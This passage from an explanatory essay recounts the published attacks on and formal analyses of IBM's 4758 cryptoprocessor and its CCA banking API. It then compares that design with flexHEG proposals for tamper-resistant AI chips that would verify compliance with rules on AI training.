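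The same trick could reveal an exportable key one byte at a time. If the user positioned the key so that only its first byte fell in a block of known zeros, that block had 256 possible values. The user could encrypt all 256 and see which one matched, then shift the key and repeat for the next byte. A 16-byte key would take about 4,096 queries. Unlike the forgery, this attack assumed that the key could start at any byte. Adida and colleagues worked from IBM's documentation, which did not rule that out.

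### Proving that no sequence works

Finding these attacks took a lot of manual work. In *Deduction with XOR Constraints in Security API Modelling*, Steel proposed looking for them automatically with a theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs. One successful sequence of commands shows that an API is insecure, but proving it secure is harder because the proof must cover sequences of every length.

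*Defending the Bank with a Proof Assistant* (Courant and Monin, 2006) gave such a proof for a simplified CCA that used Bond's one-way function. It showed that no sequence of commands would reveal the master key, the transport key, the PIN derivation key or a customer's PIN, even if an attacker had intercepted one of three key shares. The proof relied on some unproved assumptions about how to simplify XOR expressions. IBM's customers could not benefit from it directly, because Bond's change would have made CCA incompatible with existing systems and IBM had chosen different repairs.

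In 2007, Cortier, Keighren and Steel examined IBM's repairs and found a new attack on IBM's advice to send transport keys using public-key encryption (*Automatic Analysis of the Security of XOR-Based Key Management Schemes*). Anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, so an insider could send the card a key they had chosen and then export the PIN derivation key encrypted under it. IBM accepted that the attack was possible and said it would change its documentation, but argued that only an insider could carry it out and that public-key methods always carried this risk.

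IBM had also recommended dividing the commands among several people and using procedures to prevent anyone from altering a transport key. Cortier and colleagues found that IBM's example of this division mistakenly allowed one person to hold every key share. They corrected the recommendations and proved that any one of them alone would prevent attacks of this kind, however many commands the attacker used. Their program checked each arrangement in about 12 seconds or less.

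CCA was harder to analyze with general-purpose tools. *Analysis of the IBM CCA Security API Protocols in Maude-NPA* (González-Burgueño, Santiago and colleagues, 2014) used one to rediscover Bond's type-changing attack, but the tool did not finish checking two of the repaired arrangements.

All these analyses assumed that nobody could break the encryption itself, so they addressed the type-changing flaw but could not rule out key searches like the one in the $995 demonstration. They also modelled only a small part of CCA. Cortier and colleagues' main model had eight commands and omitted the two that Adida and colleagues had attacked.

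### What the certificate covered

The 4758's hardware and firmware had passed validation at Level 4 and its operating system at Level 3, but CCA had not been validated. The Cambridge researchers agreed that they had not broken the validation, but asked what assurance it could give a bank if it didn't cover the commands the bank used. They also criticised IBM's marketing, which they thought made it hard for non-experts to know what the certificate covered.

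IBM replied that the certificate was unaffected, and the hardware's designers were unhappy with how the press had reported the attack. They had a good case, because Smith and colleagues had sought validation for a platform on which others could run their own applications, and a platform's certificate cannot cover every program later installed on it. The package had kept intruders out, and IBM could repair CCA with a software update without changing the hardware.

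The certificate was accurate but a poor guide to whether a bank's keys were safe. IBM supplied CCA free with the card, so banks had reason to care about the security of the two together. A certified enclosure around an AI chip would raise the same question about what the certificate covers.

Validating CCA might not have exposed the flaws either, because laboratories did not have to try open-ended attacks on software. Level 4 required a mathematical model of the device's security rules, but the model would have helped only if it had included the right rule, for example that no sequence of commands could change a key's type. The first proofs that IBM's repairs blocked such sequences came in 2007, more than eight years after the card received its certificate.

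## How far does the design carry over to AI chips?

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would seal an AI chip in a protective enclosure with a smaller processor that checks what the chip computes. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo, proposed this as a way to enforce rules on AI development, such as a limit on the computation used to train one model. It required that nobody have a technically viable way around the check, even through sophisticated physical tampering, and that the people who set the rules be able to change them without changing the hardware.

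The original flexHEG idea came from David Dalrymple ("davidad"), who proposed chips that would enforce internationally agreed rules so reliably that no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. Dalrymple and three co-authors later concluded in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) that early versions could not achieve this. A chip cannot observe its user's intentions, and nobody could justify complete trust in an enclosure before it had been widely used. Inspectors would have to visit, so someone would have to keep a register of chips and their owners. The 2025 reports therefore extend the name flexHEG to devices that only supply evidence of how their owners use them.

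### What matches the 4758

| | IBM 4758 | flexHEG |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | Mesh and sensors around one card | Mesh or other sensors around a chip, a server tray or a rack |
| Trusted processor | Runs the application itself | Monitors a much faster chip that runs the workload |
| Proof to outsiders | Signed statement of the card's type and software | Signed statement about what the AI chip has computed |
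| Updates | The owner of each software layer signs | A set number of parties sign |
| Response to attack | Erases keys | Erases keys and may disable the chip |

The trusted processor's job changes most. The 4758 ran the banking program or the wallet itself, whereas the guarantee processor would monitor another chip's work. Petrie and Aarne would ideally put it on the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip, so that it could monitor, block or encrypt traffic without relying on the AI chip's internal design. They would also like it to be fast enough to recompute the work of one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so that it could check random samples of the results.

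A guarantee processor's signed claims would resemble the 4758's outbound authentication, but might state that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train. To count operations across many chips, each guarantee processor would keep a log with a separate total for every chip that had contributed to its data, and send the log with any data it passed on. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 again, giving 5,000. Separate entries of 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B give the correct total of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log covering a million sources would be about 30 MB.

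Updates would need signatures from several parties, possibly governments, so that none of them could impose new rules alone. A bank could run old software on its 4758 for as long as it liked. But the owner of an AI chip would have a reason to refuse updates that made the rules stricter, so the chip might need a new licence every few months, and each licence would specify the oldest version of the rules still allowed.

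The flexHEG papers contain little about IBM's cards. The memo asks for a "FIPS 140-style active mesh" and names no product. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report from the same month, cites IBM's 4769 and a device from Private Machines as existing Level 4 products. It mentions the 4758 only in a footnote on the Cambridge attack, and notes that little public information exists about the protections in current Level 4 devices. IBM's papers on the 4758 could fill part of that gap because they describe its package and the reasons for it in some detail.

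### An AI chip still works without its keys

Once a 4758 had erased a bank's keys, it held nothing worth stealing. The owner of an AI chip wants its computing power, which remains after the keys are erased, so erasure does not stop the owner from using the chip for a forbidden training run. Erasure does still protect encrypted secrets, such as the weights (learned numbers) of a trained model, and it prevents the chip from signing false claims.

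If the owner wants to avoid being caught, inspection may be enough. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip send frequent "all OK" signals, and that inspectors investigate any chip that stops sending them. But a government that had openly abandoned a treaty could turn the inspectors away and keep using the chips.

A chip could also be made to depend on the key it erases, for example by storing its firmware, the low-level software it needs to start, in encrypted form. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar response that deletes the key a chip needs to start up, and cites IBM for the use of key erasure in commercial security modules. The weakness is that many chips would use the same firmware, and Petrie and Aarne warn that one rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak a copy that worked on all of them.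 The 4758 avoided this kind of shared secret by having each card generate its own keys.

The remaining option is to disable the chip permanently:

| Method | How it works | Can makers add it without redesigning the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Antifuses | A high voltage permanently connects tiny links throughout the chip, and its circuits stop working | No |
| Overvoltage | Capacitors discharge into critical circuits and damage them | Yes |
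| Nanothermite | An electrical pulse ignites a thin reactive layer, and the heat destroys the chip | Yes, during packaging |

Petrie and colleagues' interim report leaves open whether someone could reverse antifuses on a large scale. It favours methods that are easy to manufacture and add no serious hazard, which counts against nanothermite.

All three methods need a burst of energy at the moment of attack, whereas the 4758 erased its memory by cutting the power. Capacitors inside the enclosure could store the energy. The memo also suggests a circuit that uses power to keep the nanothermite from igniting, so that a power failure would set it off. This would restore the 4758's fail-safe behaviour, but a dead battery would then destroy the chip.

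### The cost of false alarms at scale

A false alarm on a 4758 could make a bank lose one card and its keys. O'Gara and colleagues point out that even a very low rate of false alarms could disrupt a cluster of thousands of AI chips. For example, if each chip's enclosure gave one false alarm every 100 years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. If each alarm destroyed a chip, the owner would lose about 3% of the cluster over three years. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers might tolerate a total cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases and 5% if regulations required it.

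Erasing only the keys would leave the chip intact, but someone would have to certify it again, which IBM declined to do for customers' wiped cards. An AI company with hundreds of wiped chips would want them recertified, and whoever did that would need a reliable way to tell an accidental false alarm from a staged one.

Deliberate alarms could do more damage, because anyone able to trigger permanent disablement remotely could destroy a rival's entire stock of chips. Petrie and colleagues' 2025 overview therefore proposes keeping the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could set it off with a message. The 4758's tamper circuit also worked without software.

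### Heat, repairs and batteries

Trapped heat already limited the speed of the 4758, which contained a 486 processor. An Nvidia B200 can give off 1,200 watts. In their interim report, Petrie and colleagues calculate that if 700 watts from a chip of 820 square millimetres had to pass through 2 cm of solid copper, the inside would be 42 °C hotter than the outside. At 1,200 watts through the same area, the difference would be about 73 °C.

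Copper also conducts heat more than a thousand times better than solid polyurethane, and the 4758's mesh was in a urethane sheet. In the 700-watt example, a tenth of a millimetre of polyurethane placed over the chip would make the chip several hundred degrees hotter. IBM's wrapping therefore could not go between an AI chip and its cooling system.

Designers could instead put the sensing boundary outside the cooling plate. Coolant pipes would then have to cross the boundary, unless a closed loop inside passed its heat to a second loop at the wall. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a porous metal foam that lets air through without leaving a straight path inside, with radio signals to check that the foam's shape has not changed. For data, the 4758 needed only a thin, flat cable between the folds of its mesh, whereas an Nvidia H100 can exchange about 900 GB a second with neighbouring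 chips. Encrypting all of that data would take roughly 3% of the chip's computing power.

A larger enclosure, such as one around a whole rack, would be easier to design because it would depend less on the layout of each chip. But it would contain more parts that could fail, and one breach would expose every chip inside. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware caused most of the unexpected ones. At that rate, a rack of 72 chips would have an interruption about every 26 days. Many would not require opening the rack, but a package that nobody can repair, like the 4758's, would be hard to use at this scale.

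Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that a sealed rack could keep working after a few failures. This would suit Nvidia's 72-chip racks better than Google's grids of chips, because Nvidia's chips connect through central switches, while one failure in a grid disrupts the routes between other chips. If each enclosure held only one chip, staff could replace the whole enclosure, much as they replace faulty chips now.

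Batteries would also need maintenance. Technicians could replace the 4758's, but a large cluster might need thousands. One alternative is a physically unclonable function, which derives a key from measurements of tiny manufacturing variations, here in the enclosure. Damage to the enclosure changes these measurements, so the chip can no longer recreate the key. This works without a battery, but deriving the key may take seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds. Petrie and Aarne would therefore combine it with active sensors. AI chips' short working lives, which O'Gara and colleagues put at around three years, would reduce the demands on batteries and give attackers less time to study each generation.

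### State attackers and trust in the maker

An attacker who breaks a single electronic wallet can counterfeit money. Evading a limit on AI training, by contrast, might require altering thousands or millions of chips, so an enclosure could be useful even if a state could defeat it at a high cost per chip. Protecting a model's weights is harder, because an attacker may need to compromise only one chip to steal them.

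States also have resources that a dishonest bank employee lacks. They could assign thousands of specialists to the task and practise on chips they own. In an August 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether states could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could. Neither report estimates the cost per chip, the figure that matters most for rules on training.

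The 4758's users had to trust IBM's factory and its signing key. Rival states are unlikely to trust any one manufacturer this way. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that rival states could design the enclosure together and justify each choice to one another. If they could not cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor and its own enclosure, with one enclosure inside the other. The device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Aarne and Petrie think an increase in overhead from 5% to 10% might be acceptable. However, nested enclosures would make cooling and repair harder still.

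Inspectors would also need to check that finished devices matched the agreed design, which FIPS 140-1 did not require. Aarne and Petrie propose examining perhaps one device in 1,000. If 1,000 devices were sabotaged, inspectors would then have a 63% chance of examining at least one of them, although they would still have to recognise the sabotage.

### Rules that keep changing

CCA's flaws lay in sequences of individually permitted commands. Rules on AI training could fail in the same way. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who presents one large training run as several unrelated runs, each below the limit. They propose treating incoming data as a possible product of earlier computation unless an auditor vouches for it or a set delay has passed. They estimate that with a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach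 10^27 operations.

The guarantee processor would be easiest to check if developers could use only a small set of approved operations, but they would have to change how they work. Classifying unrestricted programs automatically would be more convenient but could block legitimate work or miss violations. Petrie and Aarne recommend research on a third approach, in which developers declare each operation as it happens and the guarantee processor checks a sample. This also avoids having to predict what a program will do, which can't be done reliably for every program.

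They estimate that the language for these declarations and the system for checking them would take about 20 person-years. The result would still be hard to prove secure. Researchers had proved only a small part of CCA secure, and a guarantee processor would also have to handle new training methods as developers invented them.

The proposed update process is safer than CCA's method of sharing keys in one respect. A bank officer using CCA could secretly change a transport key. In the update process, every party would sign the same finished file, so a dishonest party could withhold its signature but could not secretly change the file. However, an update could also change who may approve later updates, so the parties would have to judge each update and consider where a series of acceptable ones might lead.

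Chips could have a permanent minimum set of rules that they could always return to, which would protect owners from ever stricter rules. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that nobody could then fix a flaw in those rules without the owner's cooperation. CCA 2.41 had a similar weakness, because customers could turn off its fixes. A certificate for the enclosure and its permanent firmware would not cover rules written later, just as the 4758's certificate did not cover CCA.

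### Simpler protection first

Petrie and Aarne's plan starts with tamper-evident enclosures that use seals, locks and cameras. They estimate that adapting existing methods would take 2–10 person-years and that data centres could have the adapted enclosures within one to three years. The 4758's designers had rejected tamper evidence, but their objections are weaker for a data centre that inspectors can visit, where a cheater would have to hide changes to thousands of chips. The objections still apply to the theft of a model from a single chip. Petrie and Aarne also note that some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated.

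O'Gara and colleagues survey a wider range of mechanisms and are cautious about enclosures, because engineers have not tested existing protections extensively on high-performance AI chips and adapting them may take substantial work. They suggest extending standards like FIPS 140 to cover the demands of AI hardware, and they particularly value methods that could protect chips already in use.

Some checks do not need a sealed enclosure. Confidential computing, a set of features in current processors that isolate programs and sign records of what ran, could support checks sooner. However, researchers sometimes find serious flaws in it, and Nvidia does not claim that its version resists sophisticated physical tampering. Developers could also store fingerprints of a chip's memory at random times and later show auditors the matching data and code, though this would reveal sensitive details. Inspections,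 rewards for whistleblowers and intelligence work could provide more evidence. Petrie and colleagues accept in their overview that such measures might make flexHEG unnecessary if states trusted one another enough.

The memo aimed for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. A proof of concept was already under way in August 2024, at less than $5,000 a unit, but its builders did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne were still outlining a $10–100 million programme to develop a working system. They thought deployment could follow in two to four years if the parts fitted easily into existing hardware. They estimated that if manufacturers had to build flexHEG into new chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier AI development.
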